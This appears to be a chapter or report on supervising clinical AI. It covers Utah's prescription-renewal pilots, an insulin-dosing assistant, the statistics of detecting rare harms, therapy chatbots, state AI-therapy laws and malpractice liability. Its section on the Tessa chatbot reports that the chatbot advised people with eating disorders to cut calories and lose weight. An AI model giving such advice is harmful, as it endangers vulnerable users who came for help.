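### The programme in late 2026

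*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes Utah as the first state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. The agreement allows such renewals, but the pilot was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare described it around August. By then, the state had set up a joint working group with the medical board. The initial 12-month term ended in October, and the agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months.

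Utah has approved more pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four in October, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. August AI's pilot covers renewals. *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) reports that Nolla's pilot covers acne and uses a fixed list of creams and other skin treatments, with no oral drugs.

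Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low risk but warns of "scope creep", in which approval of a modest use quickly leads to much wider ones. The expansion gives her warning some support, and Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once it has shown its system is safe. A narrow first use is a sensible way to gather evidence, but there is a danger that officials might treat success with one task as evidence about another.

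### Insulin doses adjusted by a voice assistant

Ashwin Nayak, Sharif Vakili and colleagues at Stanford tested the insulin system in a randomised trial, which Emanuel and co-authors cite. The Stanford team published it in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023. They enrolled 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust a once-daily insulin and followed them for eight weeks. Half used a voice assistant at home, and half received standard care.

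Finding the right insulin dose usually takes several small changes. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can make it dangerously low. Patients in the first group regularly reported their blood sugar to the assistant, which told them how much insulin to take under a protocol that a clinician had set in advance. The clinician did not approve each change.

Patients with the assistant took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose, compared with more than 56 days for patients with standard care. The standard-care median has no exact value because more than half of that group had not reached the right dose when the trial ended. By then, 13 of the 16 patients with the assistant had their blood sugar under control, compared with four of the 16 with standard care.

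That is a large difference, but much of it may come from the assistant's frequent contact with patients. A nurse who phoned every day and followed the same protocol might have done as well. Few clinics could afford that, so the result is still a good argument for automating the task, though it is much weaker evidence that AI judges doses better than clinicians do.

Nayak and Vakili also founded UpDoc, which announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared its insulin product. In *Are Doctors Getting Replaced?*, Oxeon, which has invested in UpDoc, calls the product the first cleared medical device in which a large language model deals directly with patients. The clearance came through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

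Patients talk or type to the cleared system, which adjusts their insulin within limits their own physician sets, triggers follow-up laboratory tests and notes what it did in their medical record. It is in early use at Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health. On Liu and Liu's scale, this is bounded delegated action (A3).

The researchers ran the trial in 2021 and 2022, before large language models were in common use. Its results are therefore better evidence for frequent dose changes under a fixed protocol than for the conversational software UpDoc now sells. Even if the dosing rules were sound, a language model could misinterpret a patient's description of a reading or a missed dose.

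### What replaces a physician's approval

Both systems use the same four substitutes for case-by-case review, and each can miss some harms.

| Substitute | Doctronic | UpDoc | A harm it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Listed drugs that the patient already takes | Insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes | A permitted drug has become unsafe for this patient |
| Fixed rules | No new drugs or changes to treatment | Dose limits set by the patient's physician | The software applies a sound rule to a wrong reading |
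| Referral of exceptions | Conflicting information, complications or a patient's request | Clinicians handle exceptions | The patient has a problem but no symptoms |
| Later audit | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Clinicians can read the entries in the record | The harm happens before anyone looks |

The substitutes can also fail together. Suppose a man has taken the same blood pressure drug for years while his kidneys slowly fail. The drug is on the list, the dose has not changed, and he feels well and says so, so nothing prompts the software to refer him. A physician who audits the renewal from the same fill record and interview would probably miss the problem too, although a blood test would reveal it.

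UpDoc's design has two advantages here. The patient's own physician sets the limits and can tighten them for someone who is frail or has weak kidneys. A poor dose may also show up in the patient's blood sugar within a day or two, whereas a poor renewal may not show up for months. But an insulin overdose can kill within hours, so the insulin system needs firm dose limits and fast referral far more than it needs a monthly audit.

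### How many cases it takes to find a rare harm

Suppose physicians check 1,000 renewals and find no serious harm. The true rate could still be above zero. If each renewal causes serious harm with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit for p at the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. For 1,000 renewals, the limit is about 3 in 1,000.

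| Cases with no serious harm | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If Doctronic completed its first two phases without a serious harm, the true rate could still be about one in 400. At 100,000 renewals a year, that would mean around 240 patients seriously harmed each year. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without a serious harm. The insulin trial was far too small to rule out such a low rate. Even if none of the 16 patients who used the assistant had had dangerously low blood sugar, the true rate over eight weeks could have been as high as 17%.

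The real uncertainty is larger, because the rule holds only if reviewers recognise every harm and future cases resemble past ones. Updating the software or adding drugs to the list could make future cases different. Even for the present list, 1,250 patients are too few to test every drug, since an even spread would give six or seven patients per drug. If a drug seriously harmed one in 100 of the people who renewed it, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing at least one such case among that many patients.

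Sampling makes rare harms even harder to find. Suppose the service issues 10,000 renewals a month and five of them are seriously dangerous. A 5% sample has about a 22% chance of including any of the five. On average, the first would be found after four months, when about 20 patients would have received a dangerous renewal. A 10% sample would halve the delay. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase. If the company reviewed 100 of the 1,000 patients' renewals and found no harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm for that phase would be 3%.

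Physicians' renewals also cause harm, so a fair test would compare the AI's renewals with theirs, which takes even more patients. If physicians' renewals seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 and the AI doubled that rate, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Utah could find rare harms sooner by tracking hospital admissions among everyone who uses the service, instead of waiting for a bad case to appear in a sample. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any adverse outcome it learns of. But a patient who goes into hospital with kidney failure has little reason to tell the company that renewed her tablets, and may not know that the tablets contributed to it.

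## Health coaching and mental health support

A physician can audit prescription renewals without speaking to patients, but coaching and therapy need closer contact because they work only if people keep taking part for weeks or months. The professional has to keep clients engaged, notice when they are getting worse and respond in a crisis. Correcting what the software wrote may be a small part of the job, so the break-even formula leaves out much of what a coach contributes.

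Suppose an app helps half of the people who finish it. If 30 out of every 100 people finish it alone and 50 out of every 100 finish it with a coach, the coach raises the number helped from 15 to 25 out of every 100, even though the app's advice is the same.

### Supportive accountability

*Supportive Accountability* (Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman, 2011) sets out the best-known theory of how coaches help people persist with online programmes. It argues that people persist when they expect to explain their actions to someone they trust, and that this must be a human being, though contact by phone or email is enough. Automated reminders also help, but human support helped significantly more in the studies reviewed.

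Consider a woman who is taking an online course for depression. Before she starts, she and her coach agree that she will complete two written exercises a week and that the coach will read them every Friday. According to Mohr and colleagues, several details of this arrangement matter:

- The agreement covers what she does and not how depressed she feels, because holding people to results they can't directly control tends to distress them and make them less likely to persist.
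- She knows from the start that she will have to account for her work. People who learn this only afterwards tend to make excuses instead of reflecting.
- The coach explains why he can see when she logs in, since unexplained monitoring can feel like control and reduce her use of the course.
- She believes that he knows his subject, has her interests at heart and will give her something useful in return.

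Too much support from a coach can make a sound programme less effective. Highly motivated people may not need a coach, and those who already use the programme reliably may take continued check-ins as a sign that the coach doubts them. A supervisor who overrides a correct AI output does similar harm.

The theory does not require a licensed professional. Mohr and colleagues use "coach" for anyone in the role, including students and laypeople, and think some lay coaches may be as effective as professionals. But they want coaches to watch people with depression or severe mental illness for deterioration and signs of suicide risk. A student who writes excellent check-in emails might not know how to respond to a warning sign, such as a client who stops eating.

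Mohr and colleagues drew mostly on organisational psychology and laboratory studies, and acknowledged that nobody had tested the model's components in clinical programmes. Later research has tested the model only patchily. *Application of the Supportive Accountability Model in Digital Health Interventions* (Kwok, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 studies of programmes with human support. Designers had applied the model inconsistently and seldom paid explicit attention to parts other than accountability, such as the bond between coach and client.

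In the trial reported in *Does Brief Telephone Support Improve Engagement With a Web-Based Weight Management Intervention?*, people who received phone coaching did not feel significantly more accountable than those who used the website alone. Many participants had dropped out, so the trial could have missed a real effect. But people without a coach still felt moderately accountable, and the researchers suggest that the website's weekly self-monitoring, tailored feedback and human tone may have been partly responsible. A conversational system that follows up on a missed walk the next day might do more. It is less clear how long people will feel accountable to software once they realise that it will not be disappointed in them.

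### Guided and unguided internet therapy

Much of the evidence on human support comes from internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which uses online lessons and exercises to teach people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In the guided form, a professional or trained coach gives regular feedback, while in the unguided form people work through the course alone.

Unguided courses help with depression and anxiety. *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* pools 37 comparisons from 34 trials for depression and gives an effect size, Hedges' g, of 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.38). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. At 0.31, the average person who took a course ended up better off than about 62% of the comparison group, against 50% if the course had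 no effect. The estimate falls to 0.22 after excluding the weakest trials and adjusting for unpublished ones. For anxiety, the effect size is 0.45 before such adjustments.

Mohr and colleagues cite earlier meta-analyses in which only about one in eight or nine users of self-guided treatments clearly benefited. The umbrella review *Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for affective disorders, anxiety disorders and somatic conditions* reports a significant benefit in every pooled estimate for guided courses. But comparing these estimates with those for unguided courses can mislead, because the trials may have recruited different people and used different courses.

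Trials that give both groups similar courses and vary only the guidance are more informative. *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services* describes the first four trials in the table, and *Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Depressive Disorders* describes the last.

| Trial | Problem treated | Guided compared with unguided |
|---|---|---|
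| Berger and colleagues | Depression | No significant difference |
| Christensen and colleagues | Generalised anxiety | No improvement in anxiety with either, but more people completed the course with phone or email guidance |
| Gilbody and colleagues | Depression | Guided better at four months but not at 12 |
| Van Kessel and colleagues | Fatigue | Guided better |
| *Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Depressive Disorders* | Depression | Guided better by 0.24 standard deviations, not statistically significant |

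The last result is less reassuring about unguided therapy than it looks. If the difference of 0.24 were real, guidance would add nearly as much benefit as the unguided courses achieve alone. The "unguided" group could also contact a therapist with questions unrelated to the course content, so the trial compared more human contact with less, rather than with none.

Guidance does not always reduce dropout either. *Self-Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* pools 11 comparisons, in which the odds of dropping out of unguided self-help were 0.97 times those of guided self-help (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.44). The interval includes a substantial advantage for either form. Overall, human guidance seems to bring a modest average benefit that may fade within a year.

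People who are more severely ill may benefit more from guidance than a trial's average result indicates. Severe depression saps motivation, and Mohr and colleagues argue that people with little motivation of their own need the most support. If so, guidance should help more as depression gets worse, and a clinic could learn little about its sickest patients from a trial of mostly mild cases.

Average symptom scores are also a poor measure of how well a service handles crises. If one user in 500 is close to suicide and a coach gets her to hospital, the group's average hardly changes. The trials mostly measure how well a coach keeps people engaged and helps them learn, so a small difference in symptoms does not show that a service doesn't need someone to respond in an emergency.

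### An AI coach against human coaches

In a 2025 diabetes prevention trial, an AI programme without human coaching did about as well as a programme with human coaches. Mathioudakis and colleagues enrolled 368 adults who were overweight or obese and had prediabetes, which means their blood sugar was high but not yet in the diabetic range. They referred half to the AI programme, an app that came with a wireless scale, and the rest to a standard programme with human coaches.

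Both programmes lasted 12 months. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, a later analysis of the trial, describes the app's personal recommendations, lessons, self-monitoring tools and notifications that adapted to the user. The human coaches worked remotely and held 16 weekly sessions, then less frequent ones.

To succeed, participants had to keep their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, below 6.5% and meet one of the three targets in the last rows of the table. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* gives the overall result, and *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* gives the rest.

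| Result | AI programme | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Succeeded overall at 12 months | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of body weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and exercised at least 150 minutes a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points | 26.9% | 26.9% |

This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The AI programme passed, with a one-sided 95% confidence limit of −8.2 percentage points for the difference in overall success, so the margin must have been wider than that. A shortfall that large would be about a quarter of the human coaches' success rate. The trial makes a large disadvantage for the AI unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

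More people completed the AI programme than the human-coached one, which is some evidence against the theory that people persist because a human expects them to. But part of the difference arose before any coach could have had an effect, since 32 people referred to a human coach never started, compared with 12 referred to the app. Among those who did start, 68% completed the AI programme and 61% the human one. Opening an app when it suits you is also easier than attending sessions for a year. And despite the higher completion rate, no more people succeeded in the AI programme than in the human one, so the human coaches may have achieved more with those who stayed.

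The trial's results support replacing human coaches with this app, but they do not show whether adding a coach to it would have helped, because no group used both. The question matters commercially because most digital programmes of this kind still include human coaching, which may limit how many people they can serve, according to the trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention*.

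The result is a good argument for agent-only control of this task. Prediabetes progresses slowly, the advice is fairly standard, and a poor suggestion about dinner rarely causes immediate harm. An app that sends recommendations and notifications also has fewer ways to go wrong than one that will discuss anything a user types. Therapy for depression lacks both advantages, since a poor response can be dangerous right away and the conversation is open-ended.

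### Therabot

Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a much more open-ended chatbot built on a language model they trained further on therapy dialogues curated by experts. It composes its own replies, and people can start a conversation whenever they like. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) calls the study the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI.

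*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025) tested the chatbot Therabot with 210 adults from across the United States who had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers recruited them through advertisements on Meta's platforms, then gave 106 access to Therabot and put 104 on a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

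Symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating fell more among people using Therabot than among those on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Users spent an average of six hours with it, about as long as eight therapy sessions. They reported a level of trust and communication comparable to that with a human professional. This is some evidence that software can create the bond that Mohr and colleagues expected from a coach.

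A waiting list controls for people who would have recovered anyway, but not for the effects of daily attention, expecting to get better or knowing that researchers are following one's progress. Unguided courses without generative AI also tend to produce better results than a waiting list, so the trial cannot show that Therabot works better than they do. A comparison with an established online course would test that.

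Staff monitored the conversations in the Therabot trial and stood ready to step in if something worrying appeared, according to ScienceBlog. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the chatbot and its human monitors, and its result is not evidence for using Therabot unsupervised. If a staff member had corrected a dangerous reply or phoned a suicidal user, that user's good outcome would have counted in Therabot's favour.

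Even if no staff had been involved, 106 users would have been too few to rule out rare but serious harms. Michael Heinz, who led the research, said after the trial that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still need to be tested in a much larger trial.

Therabot's users often started conversations late at night, when therapists are normally unavailable. Being available at those hours is a large part of a chatbot's appeal, but it makes supervision harder. A clinician who reads the transcripts the next morning may be able to improve a treatment plan but will be too late to help someone who was in danger overnight. Even 15 minutes, the time limit for a general practitioner to rate replies from Alan's chatbot Mo, is a long wait in an emergency. A service that runs overnight needs someone on call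 during those hours, or at least a reliable way to connect users to a crisis line.

A trial could separate the software's effect from the staff's by giving everyone the same chatbot and randomly varying the human support. One group might have only emergency monitoring, another a weekly message from a lay coach, and a third a therapist who reads the conversations and adjusts the treatment. Comparing the groups' symptoms and continued use would show what the coach and therapist add. Researchers could also record each time the emergency staff stepped in, and ask independent clinicians what would probably have happened otherwise.

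### Tessa

In 2023, after its helpline staff voted to unionise, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, announced that it was closing the helpline and replacing the staff with its chatbot, Tessa, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*.

The chatbot Tessa told people seeking help with eating disorders to count calories and lose weight. AusDoc's *Chatbot for patients with eating disorders shut down after delivering harmful advice* reports that it recommended eating 1,000 fewer calories a day and measuring body fat with calipers. The psychologist Alexis Conason warned that such advice could worsen patients' symptoms. When an advocate first raised the problem publicly, the charity NEDA issued a statement dismissing her claims. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reports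 that the charity deleted the statement after evidence supported her, and took Tessa offline.

Much of this advice would be ordinary in a diabetes prevention programme, where weight loss is the aim, but it was dangerous for the people who were asking. A reviewer who checked only whether each sentence was medically reasonable could have approved it, but anyone who had worked on the helpline would probably have seen the problem at once.

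Tessa is often cited as an example of what happens when an organisation removes its human staff, but accounts differ on whether the chatbot had already replaced them. CBS News reports that it had. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) says that the charity planned to replace staff with Tessa but withdrew it less than a week after announcing the plan. Either way, an open helpline would have given users somewhere else to turn, but it would not have stopped Tessa from sending the messages. Stopping them would have required someone to read them, or to test the chatbot before launch with the questions that people with eating disorders ask.

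The Tessa case shows that a chatbot can give harmful advice and that a specialist charity's own checks did not stop it before an outsider complained. It can't show how often Tessa gave such advice, how many people followed it, or whether the helpline's staff and volunteers made fewer mistakes. It also doesn't count against every form of unsupervised help, since the trials of eating disorder self-help found no clear rise in dropout without a guide. The case is a strong reason to monitor chatbots that serve vulnerable people, but it gives little basis for estimating the risk of an unmonitored one.

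### State laws on AI therapy

Several American states have legislated without waiting for better evidence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that are not presented as therapy.

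The Act also limits what licensed professionals may do with AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and records, and to draft treatment plans if they review and approve them. But they may not let it detect clients' emotions or hold any therapeutic conversation with them. The ban on therapeutic conversation has no exception for supervised use, so a service like Therabot would apparently be illegal in Illinois even if a psychologist watched every chat.

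According to Quartz (2026), Nevada passed a similar law in June 2025 that also applies to public schools. Five more states followed in 2026, and *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) summarises their laws.

| State | Main rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | AI may not deliver mental health services independently | 17 June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Nobody may present an AI system as a qualified mental health professional | 1 July 2026 |
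| Maine | AI may not provide therapy without a licensed professional | 29 July 2026 |
| Colorado | AI therapy chatbots are illegal, and therapists face limits on their own use of AI | 12 August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy, and AI may not make independent treatment decisions | 1 January 2027 |

Ruder (2026) counts seven state laws as bans in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, but the laws differ a good deal. Tennessee's restricts what a company can claim about its product, so a chatbot marketed without such claims may still be legal there. Idaho passed the same kind of law, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*, but is not among the seven. Utah allows mental health chatbots that make the required disclosures.

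Vermont allows much more supervised use of AI than Illinois does. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026), a professional may use AI tools that meet federal privacy rules if she "reviews and approves" any mental health services. These can include FDA-authorised software, if she prescribes or recommends it. The law leaves open what approval means in a conversation. If she must approve every reply, the chatbot can hardly help clients when she is unavailable, but if she need only approve the treatment as a whole, a client could talk to the chatbot for weeks before the professional learns that something is wrong.

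California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a licensed professional to review and approve AI's therapeutic conversations with clients, except where the FDA had cleared the tool for that use, according to GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026). The Senate passed it 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, but the governor vetoed it in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

The main objection to these laws is that they take help away from people who have no therapist. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's own sponsor, reports that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Nearly three-quarters of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment. For such people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all, and even unguided courses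 are better than that on average.

Supporters of regulation point to the same shortage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) links the rise of chatbots to an overburdened mental health system, and says that companion chatbots offering supposedly therapeutic advice have led to tragic outcomes in some cases. People who cannot find a therapist are also the least likely to have anyone who notices when a chatbot's advice is making them worse. This is a good reason to require monitoring and a route to emergency help, but a weaker reason to ban a monitored service, particularly for mild anxiety or depression, because a ban does not provide more therapists.

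A ban may also push people towards less suitable software. Someone in Illinois who can't use a chatbot designed and tested for therapy can still tell a general-purpose one about her panic attacks. Whether the law covers that conversation may depend on how officials define therapy services. The Daily Herald also reports doubts about whether a company could comply just by adding a disclaimer to its website. The state will rely on complaints to enforce the law, but people harmed by advice they trusted may not realise they have anything to complain about.

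States could ease the shortage without giving up supervision by separating the coach's work from the therapist's. If lay coaches can keep people engaged as well as professionals can, a few licensed therapists could train them, handle crises and take over the hardest cases. Illinois allows peer support without a licence, but the exemption covers people and would not let a chatbot conduct therapy.

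Legislators will also need better evidence if they want to revise these laws. Vermont's advisory council on AI must recommend any further legislation by 15 January 2027. Vermont exempts studies that an ethics or privacy board has approved, but the Illinois Act has no exemption for research. A trial comparing different amounts of human support for a therapy chatbot could therefore probably go ahead in Vermont but not in Illinois.

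## Who answers when a supervised system causes harm

A client in Illinois who is harmed by a licensed therapist can sue the therapist or complain to the licensing authority. A chatbot has no licence that the authority could revoke. Many people want a supervising professional because they think a person should answer for the care, and they might still want one who caught few errors.

### Four meanings of accountability

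Suppose a hospital's software drafts the list of medicines that patients take home. After an update, it sometimes leaves out blood thinners. A physician with 30 patients to discharge approves one of these lists without noticing, and the patient has a stroke two weeks later. Someone who asks who is accountable could mean any of four things:

- **Who caused the harm?** The developer's update, the physician's oversight and the hospital's workload all contributed.
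- **Who deserves blame?** A manager who knew that nobody had time to check the lists may deserve more of it than the physician.
- **Who is legally liable?** The hospital may have to pay for its employee's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong.
- **Who owes the patient an explanation?** Probably the doctor now treating her, who may have had no part in the mistake.

The answers can be four different people or organisations. Even if patients need someone to explain a decision, it doesn't follow that the same person should pay for it or should have approved it beforehand.

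### Whether only a person can own a decision

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that accountability is the clinician's lasting role. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosis from written cases. But choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, and patients often differ from the people in clinical trials. They write that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, and that "someone must answer for that deviation".

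Parsons and Rodman think a clinician who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". A clinician who expects to see the patient again also considers which choice would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

Some evidence suggests that responsibility improves supervision, since people in a flight simulation showed less automation bias when they were responsible for the accuracy of their decisions. But a personal stake can also distort a decision, as when a physician orders a scan mainly to protect herself from a lawsuit. The company that sells the software also has something to lose, even though the software itself does not.

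The argument requires more of a clinician than being named on a form. Parsons and Rodman say that clinicians own a decision only if they think it through themselves and have something to lose if it goes wrong. A clinician named on a Doctronic renewal for a patient she has never dealt with would meet neither condition, because she does not think about the decision and Utah has promised not to discipline her merely for being named. A physician who signs 200 AI-drafted notes in an afternoon without reading them would not meet the first.

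The argument also does not require a professional to approve every output. A physician who sets the limits for UpDoc's insulin software can consider how frail her patient is and how dangerous low blood sugar would be for him. She can take responsibility for that plan even though the software chooses each dose. The American Medical Association (AMA) also leaves room for this. In *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine*, it asks physicians to apply judgment and accountability where they create the greatest value. Advisory Board quotes the AMA and its partner, DiMe, as saying that the aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today".

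Parsons and Rodman make a good case for a named clinician who has thought about the particular patient's treatment. Their case is weaker for routine steps that involve no real choice between risks. People will disagree about which steps those are, and Utah's medical board would say that even a repeat prescription is a new clinical decision.

### Blame without control

In a 2019 article, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described what she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers.

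Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to health care in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. In their example, software recommends starting insulin. The clinician may not know that the software is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its advice may make her doubt her own judgment. Yet under guidance from the National Health Service in England, the final decision is hers and she may be legally accountable for it. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest.

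The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues similarly argue in *The BMJ* that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and makes doctors the "final guarantors" of systems whose errors they cannot reliably detect.

Much of the academic literature accepts this arrangement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 papers, found 27 that discussed accountability, and 13 of those kept responsibility with the clinician. Only two pointed out that vendors, developers and the people who design clinical workflows were gaining influence over the decisions.

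The charge is most convincing when the clinician cannot check the system's output. A physician who reviews one of g-AMIE's notes can compare it with the transcript, but she has nothing to check an unexplained risk score against. Lack of understanding alone does not settle the question, because doctors already answer for decisions that depend on laboratory tests few of them could explain. That is reasonable because laboratories measure their error rates and answer for their own mistakes. A similar arrangement for AI would address much of the complaint while keeping the supervisor.

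Lawton and colleagues also argue from legal rules and do not count how many clinicians have paid for an AI system's mistake. They add that, besides losing money, clinicians involved in a serious error can suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Working out what went wrong can help them recover, but the cause is much harder to find if nobody can explain the software's output.

They propose that the software predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, rather than recommend insulin. The clinician and patient would then choose together. This would give the clinician a more familiar job and the patient a bigger part in the decision. But it wouldn't protect them from bad predictions, which made clinicians less accurate in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

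### A disputed thyroid nodule

Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is harmless, although an AI tool has flagged it. The endocrinologist has to act before anyone knows whether the doctor or the tool is right.

| Her choice | If the nodule is harmless | If the nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the flag and order a biopsy | The patient has an unnecessary biopsy. The doctor faces little legal risk unless it causes a complication. | The biopsy finds the cancer, and the doctor's misjudgment does no harm. |
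| Override the flag | The patient avoids a biopsy. The doctor spends time recording her reasons and reassuring the patient. | The diagnosis comes late. The patient can sue the doctor and use the flag as evidence. |

Suppose she is right in 97 of 100 such disagreements. If she always overrides the flag, 97 patients avoid an unnecessary biopsy and three have a delayed diagnosis. Whether this is better for patients depends on how harmful the delay is. Many thyroid cancers grow slowly, and a repeat scan in a few months might catch one in time. But to protect herself legally, she should nearly always order the biopsy.

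A biopsy is also the safer course for her when the tool classifies a nodule as harmless but she is suspicious. Fear of liability therefore encourages more biopsies whether the suspicion comes from her or the tool, and patients bear the discomfort and often the cost.

Legal pressure to agree with the AI makes care worse when the tool is poor but can improve it when the tool is very good. In the break-even formula, a supervisor who is afraid to override the AI corrects fewer of its errors but also makes fewer wrong overrides. Suppose fear halves both rates for the supervisor who corrects 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs. With an AI that errs in 20% of cases, she then leaves 180 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 160. With an AI that errs in 2%, she leaves about 41 instead of 61.

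### What to do about a disagreement

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, consider three rules for when a clinician and an AI disagree: defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask a second physician. They test the rules on a hypothetical case of a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. In this case, an AI system that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, who has heard the patient's worries about bleeding, would rather give no drug and watch the patient closely. Guidelines do not resolve the disagreement, because a clot in the lung can kill but a small one may not need treatment.

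Pozzi and colleagues find a problem with each rule:

- If Dr Parker defers to the AI, she may be unable to give the patient the reasons for the treatment.
- Guidelines that let her overrule it rarely say when she should.
- A second physician takes time that the patient may not have, and could propose yet another treatment.

Asking for a second opinion only after a disagreement also misses cases where the physician and the AI agree but are both wrong. In those cases, the AI's agreement can make the physician more confident in her mistake.

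Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the physician first work out why her judgment differs from the AI's advice. She may have evidence that the system lacks, or the same risks may be weighted differently. The AI's advice might lead Dr Parker to a compromise, such as a short course of blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure for all disagreements.

This is good advice for a physician who must explain herself to the patient, because she will know why she departed from the recommendation. It is less useful to a hospital. Without a procedure, a physician whose compromise goes wrong has no rule to cite in her defence. A compromise isn't necessarily safer, since a short course could cause bleeding and still fail to prevent another clot. And an emergency physician with a full waiting room may not have time to trace the source of each disagreement.

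### Malpractice law

To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient must show that the clinician owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her injury. A jury usually decides after hearing experts from both sides. German law requires much the same proof, but the court appoints its own medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). In both countries, the main question is whether a reasonably careful practitioner could have acted as the clinician did.

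Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* suggests that courts may ask whether a clinician evaluated the AI's recommendation critically and whether a similarly trained physician would have relied on it. She could be at fault for trusting a bad recommendation or for ignoring a good warning, but she is not liable merely because the AI was wrong.

As AI improves, courts will have to decide whether a careful doctor must follow its advice. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law a better average record is not enough to create that duty. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor treating a particular patient, and it may do badly for groups that were rare in its training data. Berz thinks the duty could arise only if regulators have approved the tool, a respected body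 has endorsed it and the doctor can understand the reasons for its output in clinical terms. Even then, the doctor could reject the advice for a good reason.

By contrast, the legal scholar Michael Froomkin and his co-authors, whom Berz cites, expected in 2019 that malpractice law would require the use of machines in some areas once the machines were demonstrably better at diagnosis.

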